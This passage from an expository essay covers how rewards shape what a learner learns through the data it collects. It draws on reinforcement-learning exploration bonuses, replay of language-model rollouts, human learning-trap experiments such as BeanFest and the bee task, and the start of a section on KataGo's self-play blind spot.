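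The training objective matters even more in an experiment with language models. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the answers a model produced during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers in their original order. When they repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates, the copy improved at first, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 100.

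With perfectly reproducible arithmetic, the copy would have followed the original exactly. Sheng and colleagues explain how small differences can grow. For each problem, the average update pushes the copy's policy π̂ to increase

−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂)

where π is the policy that produced the answers, π⁺ is that policy restricted to correct answers, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The first term pulls the copy towards correct answers, and the second pushes it away from π. The second has no effect while π̂ and π are identical, but once they differ, it can drive them further apart.

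Another copy learned to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong, without seeing any rewards. With one update per batch, its scores on each of four benchmarks differed from the original run's by an average of about one percentage point or less. The order of the data mattered. In reverse order, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest answers. Training repeatedly on only the final batch brought performance close to the original model's final level on three benchmarks.

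Imitation probably avoids the tandem failure because it directly raises the probability of the actions in the data, whereas Q-learning can pick an untried action whose value it overestimates. The imitating copy also gives unusually clean evidence that reward can affect a learner indirectly, since reward could reach the copy only through the data. But those data already contained the improved policy, as answers to copy, and the researchers measured test scores without examining the model's concepts.

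## What exploration bonuses do to the data and to what is learned

Designers who want a learner to collect wider data can pay it to do so. They add an *exploration bonus* to the reward for the task:

r = r_task + β × r_bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. This uses the indirect channel on purpose, but the bonus also enters the training signal, so any improvement may have come through either channel.

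### What earns a bonus

Apart from the visit count, which is the oldest of them, the formulas below follow Hou, An and Du's *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025).

| Bonus | Formula | Highest for |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√N(s) | states with few visits |
| Prediction error | ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖² | outcomes the learner's model predicts badly |
| Random network distillation | ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖² | observations unlike earlier ones |
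| Ensemble disagreement | Var_i[f_i(s, a)] | actions whose results several models predict differently |
| Information gain | KL(p(θ∣D) ‖ p(θ)) | data that change the learner's beliefs most |

A count-based bonus can be proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the fourth visit gives half the bonus of the first and the hundredth gives a tenth. This works if the learner can list its states, but for a robot with a camera, every picture would count as a new state.

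The prediction-error bonus compares φ(s′), the representation of what happened, with the learner's forecast φ̂(s, a). *Random network distillation* (RND) gives the learner an arbitrary task instead. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and a second, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the pictures the robot takes. f̂ copies f well on familiar kinds of picture and poorly on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble is a set of models with different starting weights, which tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little.

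For information gain, θ is the learner's model parameters, p(θ) is its beliefs about them before seeing data D, and p(θ∣D) is its beliefs afterwards. Suppose the robot thinks the kitchen door is equally likely to be always locked or always unlocked. If it pushes the door once, it learns which is true and gains one bit of information. A second push gains it nothing. The exploring learners in Shilova and colleagues' maze chose their moves using a similar quantity.

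The bonuses differ when an outcome is random. Suppose a faulty light in the kitchen is on half the time, and the robot already knows this. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every visit, so the prediction-error bonus never fades. The information-gain bonus is zero, and the disagreement bonus is also zero once every member of the ensemble has learned to predict 0.5.

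### Going somewhere for the first time

A robot receives the novelty bonus for a room only after entering it, so the bonus can draw the robot back to a room it has already visited instead of toward a new one. Suppose the robot stands at a junction with a room on each side. Its value estimates for both turnings start at zero, and it always takes the turning with the higher estimate. It breaks the tie by going left and earns a bonus of 1. On later visits the bonus falls to 0.71, then 0.58, but it stays above zero, and so does the estimate for turning left. The estimate for turning right is still zero, so the robot never goes there.

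Random moves usually break this deadlock, and a network may generalise the left room's bonus to the right one. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a learner that did not depend on either. They call the missing property *first-visit optimism*. Their method, VBE, leaves the reward alone and adds the bonus when the learner chooses an action. It takes the action with the highest

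q(s, a) + c × b(s, a), where b(s, a) = max_i |f̂_i(s, a) − f_i(s, a)|

Here q is the ordinary value estimate, c is a scaling factor, each f_i is a random network with fixed weights, and each f̂_i is a network that learns to match it. Before training, the outputs of the two networks differ for almost every action, so an action has a bonus before the learner has ever tried it. As the robot explores the left room, the error for turning left shrinks and turning right becomes more attractive.

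If f̂_i simply copied f_i, the bonus for an action could vanish after a few tries even when the action led to a large unexplored region. Wahab and colleagues therefore make f̂_i learn f_i as if it were a forecast of future reward. They invent a reward for each step:

R_i = f_i(s, a) − γ f_i(s′, a′)

Summing these rewards along a path with discounting cancels the second term of each step against the first term of the next, leaving only f_i(s, a). The fixed network's output is therefore the exact long-run value of the invented reward, and the error can in principle reach zero. But f̂_i learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so errors about a distant room sustain the bonus for actions that lead towards it.

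In a test without task reward on a grid with 1,275 states, every method soon reached about 300 states. VBE visited all 1,275 within 10,000 episodes, while RND did not. A version of VBE that copied the random networks directly covered more states than RND but fewer than the full method.

This was the hardest case for RND, because the learners stored each state separately and so could not generalise from one to another. On six Atari games, where both methods used networks, neither was clearly better. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that RND reached every part of a maze with a simulated walking robot, but in a task that involved picking up a cube, RND moved the cube through fewer positions than a standard algorithm with no novelty bonus.

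### Rewards with the same optimum and different data

VBE's bonus affects only the choice of actions, so the main value estimates still train on the task reward. A bonus in the reward itself can change which policy is best, since a robot that earns enough from novelty will neglect the charger. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this. Give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add

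γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first cancels. The robot starts in the same place whatever its policy, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

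This guarantee covers the best policy but not how the robot behaves while learning it. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the kitchen and γ is 0.95. For a robot four steps away, a step closer earns 0.95 × (−3) + 4 = 1.15, and a step further away earns 0.95 × (−5) + 4 = −0.75. A robot that has not yet found its charger will therefore head for the kitchen at first, until its learned estimates for later states offset these additions. Without the additions, it would wander at random. Both robots can end up with the same policy, but the first will have far more early pictures of the kitchen.

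Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these additions makes the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start out higher by Φ(s). In Q-learning, the error behind each update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and grouping each Φ with the Q for the same state gives the ordinary error for a learner that uses Q + Φ. A potential therefore acts like a set of first guesses. Training eventually corrects them, but they influence which places the learner visits before it does.

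### An avoidable penalty

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a much more damaging case. The learner has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so it can succeed by remembering where it stepped off. It has 128 moves and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the end. In one version of the task, each step off the path also subtracts 1/128 from its reward.

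The researchers tested six network designs, five of them with memory, and trained each ten times. The designs with memory succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes without the penalty, but none of the six designs succeeded in any test episode with it. The typical learner trained with the penalty never fell during the last 80% of training. It moved at random on squares it knew to be safe until time ran out. Its value estimates had almost no error because it correctly predicted that it would earn nothing, and its new data contained no evidence that it could do better.

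Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is clearest for a learner that already knows the path, since one that doesn't has to fall a few times to find it. But the penalty for a fall is less than a hundredth of the reward for success, so the search should still be worthwhile for a learner with a good memory.

They then added one of two bonuses, neither of which has the potential-based form. E3B, which starts afresh in every episode, is

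φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of features of the current observation and C summarises the features seen so far in the episode, plus a small constant λ on its diagonal. If each square had its own feature, the bonus would be 1/(n + λ) after n visits, so it works much like a visit count. The other bonus, NovelD, rewards only first visits within an episode, and only when the new observation is sufficiently more novel than the last one by RND's measure.

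With either bonus, the two best designs succeeded in 55–59% of episodes despite the penalty, about as often as they did with a bonus and no penalty. The design without memory still failed almost every time. E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet one of the two best designs recovered equally well with both. The bonus could therefore be smaller than the penalty, as long as it got the learner moving off the safe squares again.

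Two more tasks in the study help show that the bonuses worked through the data. In one, the learner can see only a small area, so it has to go and look at an object near the start, then go down a corridor and turn towards the matching object at a junction. Without a bonus, three of the designs chose correctly 49–50% of the time, which is chance. With E3B, they chose correctly 91–98% of the time. They had learned to distinguish the objects and act on the difference, which is good behavioural evidence of a concept, although the researchers did not examine the networks' internal activity. A fourth design already scored 86% without a bonus and gained nothing from E3B.

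In the other task, the learner sees ten symbols in a fixed order and then has to repeat them backwards. Its actions don't affect which symbols it sees, and neither bonus changed any design's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. This is the expected result if a bonus helps mainly by changing the data.

Exploration bonuses can also lower success rates. When each step forward along the invisible path earned a reward, one design succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B. The language-model agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) did not need a novelty bonus.

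In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) deal with penalties on actions by training two policies. One is trained on the task reward, and the other is trained to reach places where the first one's value estimates are most wrong. The learner mixes the two when it collects data. The first policy's objective does not change, so the second policy can influence the first only through the stored experience. Combined with a standard algorithm, this method worked well with frequent rewards, rare rewards and action penalties, without retuning.

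### Curiosity and visual features

Researchers have used curiosity to train vision since at least 2018, when Haber and colleagues built a simulated agent with a world model and a second model that predicted the world model's errors, so that the agent could seek them out. In 2021, Du, Gan and Isola rewarded a policy for finding images that a visual network handled badly, while training the network to handle them better.

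In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with a simulated robot arm and hand. A vision network compresses each camera image and reconstructs it, while a separate world model predicts the next compressed image from the robot's action. The vision network is trained only to reconstruct images, and its loss includes neither the bonus nor the world model's error, so a bonus can affect the network only by changing which images it gets.

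The researchers compared five ways of collecting images over 10 million steps, with the same camera, network design and training schedule. They then tested the vision networks on the same 3,000 images of the robot in random positions:

| How the robot collected its images | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.08 |
| Bonus for images that are hard to reconstruct | 3.24 |
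| Bonus for results that are hard to predict | 3.12 |
| Both bonuses | 3.02 |
| Both, with prediction errors measured against their expected level | 2.77 |

The best method had 14.5% less error than the reconstruction bonus alone and matched that bonus's final result after about 4 million steps. Over three repeats, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the average for the reconstruction bonus and 4.1% for the best method. The 14.5% gap is therefore probably real, but the 3.7% gap between the two single bonuses could easily be due to chance.

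The robots then spent another million steps in a scene with objects. The robot with both bonuses moved objects more than 5 cm about 18% more often, and its vision network had 17% less error on the parts of the image that showed objects. In one recorded run, the reconstruction bonus did not track the movement of objects, while the prediction bonus often rose when an object moved. A picture of a cup in a new place may be no harder to reconstruct than the picture before it, even though the robot could not have predicted where the cup would go.

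This is strong evidence that a bonus can improve a visual representation by changing only the data. The evidence about concepts is weaker, because lower reconstruction error means that the network keeps more detail, and the researchers did not test whether it distinguishes one object from another or whether a robot could use the features for a task.

### Exploration and new situations

Wider experience may also help a learner in environments it has not trained on. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu argued in 2023 that exploration during training helps learners generalise to new levels of a game. A route that earns no reward in the training levels may be needed in a new one.

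*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested something similar in grids with nine rooms. A learner with a novelty bonus explored widely at first, but its visits soon narrowed to the shortest path between the start and the goal. The paper's method, SIERL, keeps exploring outward from the edge of the area it has covered. Both reached the main goal about equally well, but SIERL was substantially better at reaching goals in random places. The novelty bonus fades as places become familiar but the task reward does not, so a learner with this bonus can solve its task and still learn little about the rest of its surroundings.

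Broader data can also help learners that never act during training. Chen and colleagues gave passive learners data from an agent that sought out disagreement among the models in an ensemble. These data covered more of the environment than data from an agent pursuing the task, and partly made up for the passive learners' inability to test their own mistakes. The learners' world models were more accurate even in regions far from the usual routes, though this did not always improve performance on the task.

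### Retraining on recorded experience

In most of these experiments, the bonus changed the reward as well as the data. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated these effects by training new learners on recordings of the original learners' experience. Jev is a commercial model that takes a description of a situation and picks from a list of answers. In this study, it rated how novel each state was, given the learner's earlier observations and visit counts, and the rating was used as a bonus.

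The researchers took the first 10,000 steps recorded by learners with Jev's bonuses and by an ordinary learner without them. They trained identical new learners on each recording, using only the task reward, with the same settings and sampling order. In LavaGap, where the learner must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, the new learners succeeded more often when they trained on data collected with the state-novelty bonus. Data collected with Jev's bonuses also helped in a task with four rooms, but the results were mixed in another task with several rooms.

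This is a clean test of how data affects learning. The new learners never received a bonus, so it could not affect them through the training signal. They also chose no actions during training, so an early advantage could not lead to better data later. That leaves the recorded experience as the explanation for differences between them. However, there were only three repeats, and the researchers measured task success, not what the networks represented.

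In LavaGap, the two datasets also had the same average spatial coverage, so the gain did not come from visiting more places. But this measure counts each position once, regardless of how often the learner goes there or what it does, so two datasets can have the same coverage even if one contains many more crossings of the gap.

In the reverse experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the experience fixed and changed only the bonuses. They replaced each rating with the average for states with a similar number of visits at a similar stage of training. Learners did better with the original ratings in two of three tasks and about the same in the third, so the bonus seems to have helped through the training signal too.

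### Noise that never stops being new

As *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) recounts, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a bonus for prediction error in 1991. A learner that receives this bonus may settle in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. It then keeps collecting new data that teach it nothing. This well-known weakness is called the *noisy TV* problem. In a second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber suggested rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error.

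Hou and colleagues' method follows that suggestion. Its bonus is the model's expected error before the latest update minus its expected error afterward, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the robot has learned the odds for the faulty kitchen light, the two errors are equal, so the bonus disappears.

They tested it on a simulated car in a valley. The car had an additional control that froze it in place and replaced its observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each learner visited, with and without this control:

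| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress held up best against the noise, but without the noise it covered less than two of the other bonuses did. Ensemble disagreement should stop rewarding randomness once its models agree, yet it also lost a third of its coverage. The models need many examples to agree on an average, and until they do, the bonus rewards noise as if it were worth learning.

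### Novelty that the representation leaves out

The last bonus in that table was meant to resist noise. It measures prediction error only in features that help identify which action the learner has just taken, so it should ignore noise the learner can't affect. It probably failed here because the learner could trigger the noise itself, which made a burst of random numbers a reliable sign that it had just used the additional control.

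The same filter can also hide things that matter. Suppose the robot's features record only what its own actions change. The colour of the sign on a door never changes when the robot moves, so red and blue signs have the same features, and the first red sign earns the same bonus as the hundredth blue one. In general, if φ(x) = φ(y), any bonus that depends only on φ is equal for x and y. Such a bonus cannot guide the learner towards a distinction that φ has lost, and it may lead the learner to treat the unexplored case as familiar. RND avoids this problem because its random network works on the original picture, but that also exposes it to static.

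A bonus can also run out before the representation is fully trained. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) describes this in agents that combine vision with a language model. The agent earns a bonus for errors in predicting visual features, but a small connecting network soon learns an easy way to reduce those errors, long before the image-processing part has adapted. The paper calls this "curiosity drain" and counters it by resetting the connecting network whenever progress stalls, while keeping the image-processing part, so that familiar scenes earn a bonus again.

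A learner's representations can drive exploration even without a bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives no reward, only a single goal state. It heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first nearly all states look alike to it, so unvisited places attract it from the start, much as in VBE. Each failed trip makes the representations of states along the way less similar to the goal's, so the learner tries elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the representations of states on the successful route become more similar to the goal's, and it takes that route again. But similarity can mislead it. In tests, the learner went to places that resembled the goal even when they were far from it, and avoided places that did not resemble it even when they were close.

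## Evidence from people and animals

Someone who never eats oysters because they look disgusting gets no evidence about how they taste. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) use this example in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* to introduce experiments in which people see an outcome only for what they choose to approach. In most laboratory studies of category learning, by contrast, the experimenter tells people after every answer whether they were right, so their choices don't determine which data they get.

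### BeanFest

Fazio and his co-authors designed BeanFest, a game in which players see one bean at a time and decide whether to eat it. The beans have ten possible shapes, from circular to oblong, and ten possible numbers of speckles. Players start with 100 units of energy and lose one on every trial. Eating a good bean adds 10 units and eating a bad one takes away 10, but a player who refuses a bean learns nothing about it. Good and bad beans form separate patches on the 10-by-10 grid of shapes and speckles, so a simple rule such as "more speckles are worse" doesn't work.

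In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then judged beans as good or bad without feedback. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they ate fewer and fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. The asymmetry is the same as with the robot and its chargers, because players who overrated a bean ate it and discovered their mistake, while those who underrated one left it alone and didn't find out.

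The test also included 26 beans the players had never seen. Equal numbers of these most resembled a good bean and most resembled a bad one, but players judged about 62% of them bad.

Fazio and colleagues tested whether players learned the bad beans better because they paid more attention to bad outcomes. In one version of the game, half the players also saw what a refused bean would have done. These players learned both kinds equally well, whereas an attention bias should still have favoured the bad beans. They were still inclined to judge new beans bad, however. So the errors about familiar beans seem to have come from missing data, while the judgements of new beans came from giving more weight to resemblance to bad beans than to good ones.

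Players' answers matched the beans' true values about equally closely with and without the extra feedback, so the feedback mainly changed which mistakes they made. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect a habit of answering "bad" when unsure.

In another experiment, good beans earned some players 10 points and bad ones lost them 2, while for other players good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. The first group approached beans on 73% of trials and the second on 63%, and the first group had a smaller gap between its knowledge of good and bad beans. Once the researchers controlled for how often each player approached, the payoffs had little relation to the gap. This suggests that the payoffs affected learning mainly by changing how often players approached beans, but a bean that loses a player 10 points may also be easier to remember than one that loses 2.

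The researchers had found a similar result with equal payoffs. They told some players that the game was about gaining points and had them guide cartoon animals through mazes to food. They told other players that it was about avoiding losses and had them help the animals escape predators. The first group approached more beans, 69% against 56%, and again had a smaller gap.

In the last experiment, 75 students read notes, supposedly from earlier players, that recommended or warned against circular beans with few speckles. The advice could be true or false. By their fourth encounter with these beans, players who had read a false recommendation avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Players who had read a false warning mostly avoided the beans through all 15 encounters, and did far worse on them in the test than any other group. When the beans were good, the number of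 times a player ate them correlated with the player's accuracy at 0.89.

### Settling for half a rule

BeanFest shows that avoidance can preserve a wrong estimate of value. Avoidance can also keep people from discovering which features matter. Psychologists call a false belief a *learning trap* if it discourages the exploration that would correct it.

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) asked people to play a beekeeper. The 16 kinds of cartoon bee differ in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which has two versions. Only two of these features determine whether a bee is dangerous. For example, bees with both spots and antennae may be dangerous and all others friendly. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earns a small reward, approaching a dangerous one brings a larger loss, and avoiding a bee earns nothing.

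Suppose a player decides that all spotted bees are dangerous. The player approaches the eight striped kinds, which are all friendly, and avoids the eight spotted kinds, although four of them are friendly too. The player never gets stung but misses a third of the available honey.

Rich and Gureckis tested 101 people. Some saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, while others saw every outcome. After 64 trials, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the second. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely.

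The researchers simulated the task with a learner that shifts its attention towards features that have predicted outcomes. The learner fell into the trap when it saw outcomes only for the bees it approached. It avoided the trap when it saw the same number of outcomes for bees picked at random, so a shortage of data was not the cause. A version that could not shift its attention also avoided it. In this model, the trap requires both narrowing attention and data that depend on the learner's choices.

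Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, reported that people reliably fell into the trap, even with interventions that should have helped. About 45% settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the correct one, according to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* FORRT's register of replications lists two successful replications of *The limits of learning*. One found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

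The largest recent test varied the order in which 456 people met the bees, which had three features instead of four (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025, *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*). In the misleading order, one of the three safe combinations appeared only after people had met dangerous bees, so at first a single feature perfectly separated safe bees from dangerous ones. In the helpful order, people saw all three safe combinations before the first dangerous bee. These orders applied to the first 24 of 96 learning trials. The table gives the two rules that people followed in the final test; the remaining people followed neither.

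| Outcomes shown | Early order | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| For every bee | Misleading | 72% | 8% |
| For every bee | Helpful | 84% | 4% |
| Only for bees approached | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only for bees approached | Misleading | 40% | 43% |
| Only for bees approached | Helpful | 54% | 29% |

The misleading order did little harm to people who saw every outcome. Among people who saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, it doubled the share who fell into the trap, even though the next six bees were all of the safe kind that had been missing. A misleading start therefore lasts mainly when people's own choices keep them from seeing the outcomes that would correct it.

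Before starting, everyone had to pass a quiz on which features varied, so the trapped players knew about the feature they ignored. But they had not learned that it mattered in combination with the other one. They were much like the robot in the earlier example, which sees coloured signs as it drives past but never learns what the colours predict.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how people divided their attention by fitting a model to their choices. When people saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, the misleading order shifted their estimated attention more strongly towards one feature. But these estimates come from the same choices that show the trap, so they are weaker evidence than a separate measurement. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports experiments that measured attention with an eye tracker, and many people again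 settled on a one-feature rule.

### What gets people out

More practice doesn't seem to help. Budiono and colleagues gave trapped players another 64 learning trials, and in their second experiment none of the 19 who practised alone found the correct rule. Putting the early trials in a better order has not helped much either. Liu and colleagues tried it in their main experiment and two follow-ups, and saw fewer people trapped in only one of the three.

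Watching someone else's choices can help a trapped learner escape. Budiono and colleagues let trapped players watch a partner, actually a computer program, without seeing the outcomes of its choices. About a third of the 25 players whose partner followed the correct rule learned that rule. When the partner followed the other one-feature rule, more than 90% of players stayed trapped, even though this partner approached exactly the friendly bees that the player was wrongly avoiding. The researchers suspected that players found it hard to work out the partner's rule, or thought the partner was incompetent because it avoided so many good bees.

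Reversing the gains and losses had a much larger effect in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021). In the usual version of the experiment, three quarters of the bees gave a point and the rest took away three. Among people who saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, 39% ended up with a one-feature rule. When three quarters of the bees instead took away a point and the rest gave three, the odds of following the correct rule in the final test were about eight times as high. Telling people in advance how common gains and losses were did not remove the benefit.

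Li and colleagues suggest that losses draw attention and encourage people to explore. A simpler explanation is that the reversal lets people see their mistake. Someone with a one-feature rule still approaches half the bees, but now half of those cause a loss. The rule earns 8 points per 16 bees under either set of payoffs, compared with 12 for the correct rule, but only the reversed payoffs produce losses that a second feature would explain. This fits the earlier prediction that reward-seeking learners make finer distinctions among things they approach than among things they avoid. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one based on attention.

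### Children who try the costly option

Children are less likely than adults to settle on a wrong rule by avoiding options that might bring a penalty. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used wooden blocks with black or white spots or stripes. Three of the four kinds of block set off a machine and earned a reward, while trying the fourth kind brought a penalty. Adults tended to settle on a one-feature rule, such as that only spotted blocks work. Children aged four to seven tried more of the blocks and learned the real rule better.

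When the researchers asked for predictions, both children and adults expected a block to turn out badly if it resembled one that had. The children were more willing to try it anyway, so their choices do not seem to come from drawing different conclusions from a bad outcome.

In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik controlled what evidence each learner received. Children who received the kind of evidence that adults usually generate learned like adults, and adults who received the kind that children generate learned like children. The difference in learning therefore depended on the evidence rather than the learner's age. Adults could also learn well from evidence they would not have gathered themselves, unlike most of the networks that trained passively on another network's Atari games. However, sorting four kinds of block is a far easier task than playing Atari.

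Exploring made the children less efficient than adults at collecting rewards, even though they used what they had learned to get more of them. A learner can therefore know more about its environment than another learner does and still use that knowledge less effectively.

Attention may explain part of the children's advantage in other tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky in which the relevant features changed without warning. Children who had spread their attention widely early on were more likely than adults to notice the change. The children in that study may have noticed more of what they saw, as well as choosing to see more.

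### The hot stove effect

In organisational research, the general pattern behind these experiments is called the *hot stove effect*. Denrell and March (2001) named it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then won't sit on a cold one either. They suggested that an aversion to risk or change, which people often attribute to the character of a person or company, could come from learning itself. A learner can drop a good but risky option without any dislike of risk, as the robot did when it gave up the better charger after a few failures.

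Jerker Denrell later applied the idea to impressions of other people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). Suppose someone has two equally pleasant acquaintances, a colleague and a neighbour. Each meeting goes well (+1) or badly (−1) with equal probability, and an impression is the average of the meetings so far. The person has to meet the colleague twice, so the average impression of the colleague is 0. The person meets the neighbour a second time only if the first meeting went well. The impression of the neighbour therefore stays at −1 half the time, ends at +1 a quarter of the time, and ends at 0 a quarter of the time, which averages to −0.25.

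If people must keep meeting members of their own group but can avoid outsiders, they will end up with a worse impression of outsiders, because they correct mistaken bad impressions only of people they keep meeting. Denrell offers this effect as one explanation of discrimination and in-group bias that doesn't require anyone to start out prejudiced.

The bias doesn't require complete avoidance either. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep sampling an option they think poorly of, but less often. Suppose a bad first meeting leads to one more meeting and a good one leads to nine more. After a bad start, the average impression is −0.5, because only one ordinary meeting dilutes the first. After a good start, nine ordinary meetings dilute the first, so the average is 0.1. The overall average is −0.2, nearly as low as before.

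The experimental support for this account is uneven. Giving players false warnings in BeanFest resembles spreading a prejudice, and most players who believed the warnings never collected the evidence against them. But people, unlike beans, may notice when others avoid them and respond. Rich and Gureckis observed in 2015 that researchers had found it surprisingly difficult to produce the basic hot stove effect in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. One reason may be that people value information. In the first block of the bee task, participants who had to approach a bee to learn its outcome approached more bees than those who saw every outcome. The learning trap still occurs because the one-feature rule seems to work perfectly, which gives people little reason to explore further.

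Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have also proposed the hot stove effect as an explanation for animals' aversion to risk and novelty. But an animal may have good reason to be cautious, for instance if one bad meal could kill it, so avoidance alone is weak evidence that the animal has learned something false.

### When reward changes the map and exposure stays the same

Reward can also change how people represent things they see equally often. In *Reward morphs non-spatial cognitive maps in humans*, Moneta, Doeller and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of trees with different numbers of leaves and fruits. These two numbers act like coordinates that place each tree on an abstract map. Before and after learning about rewards, participants saw a target tree and judged which of two others was more like it.

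In between, they repeatedly chose between two trees and learned which ones earned rewards. For one group the rewarding trees were in the top left of the map, and for the other in the bottom right. The researchers sampled all four areas of the map equally. Afterwards, accuracy on the similarity task was nearly four percentage points higher in each group's rewarded area, with no significant change elsewhere. In the neighbouring areas, people became more likely to choose the tree in the direction of the reward, whether or not it was the right answer.

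The change persisted after learning, in a task that gave no rewards. The researchers compare this change to a gravitational pull that draws the brain's representations towards the rewarded area, making them denser there and sparser around it. The brain scans are preliminary. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, did not increase significantly in the rewarded area across the group, although people with larger increases tended to improve more.

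This is evidence for the direct channel, because both groups saw the whole map but had rewards in different places. The match is not perfect, because equal time on the screen doesn't guarantee equal attention. Participants also chose which tree in each pair to select, so they may have seen more outcomes for the trees they preferred.

The two channels are harder to separate in animals that move freely. Moneta and colleagues cite recordings in which cells that represent places fired more near a reward or shifted their preferred locations towards it. An animal usually also spends more time near a reward, so a change in its map could come from either channel unless researchers match or correct for its visits. The experiments in which mice saw the same images with or without reward avoid this problem because the mice did not choose what to look at.

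Showing people the outcomes of choices they did not make, as in BeanFest, changes the data without changing the payoffs. It also gives them more information, and only the bee simulation controlled for that. Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the other's evidence, which is a stronger test of whether the data explain a difference between groups. Changing only the payoffs does not separate the effect of the data from any direct effect of the payoffs on learning.

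A more complete test could pair each paid BeanFest player with an unpaid partner who watches the same beans and outcomes but makes no choices. If the partners also learned the bad beans better, the data the players selected would be enough to explain the gap. If only the paid players did, the cause would have to be something other than the data, such as reward's effect on attention or memory, or the act of choosing.

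## Go programs and the circular groups they misjudge

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, normally plays far better than any human. But it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat, because it misjudges a kind of position that hardly ever came up in its training games. KataGo produces those games by playing against itself, so its own moves helped keep such positions out of its data.

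### How KataGo fills its own training set

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty spaces, or *eyes*, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When each player is trying to capture the other's group and neither group has two eyes, the group with more liberties usually survives, so a strong player has to count liberties well.

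KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. KataGo plays games against itself this way, then trains its network to predict the winner and the moves the search favored. The improved network plays the next games.

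Winning affects KataGo's network both directly and through its training data. The direct effect comes from training the network to predict, among other things, the result of each game. The search also favours moves that seem likely to win, and those moves determine which positions appear in the data. As KataGo improves, positions that come only from moves it rates as bad become rare.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

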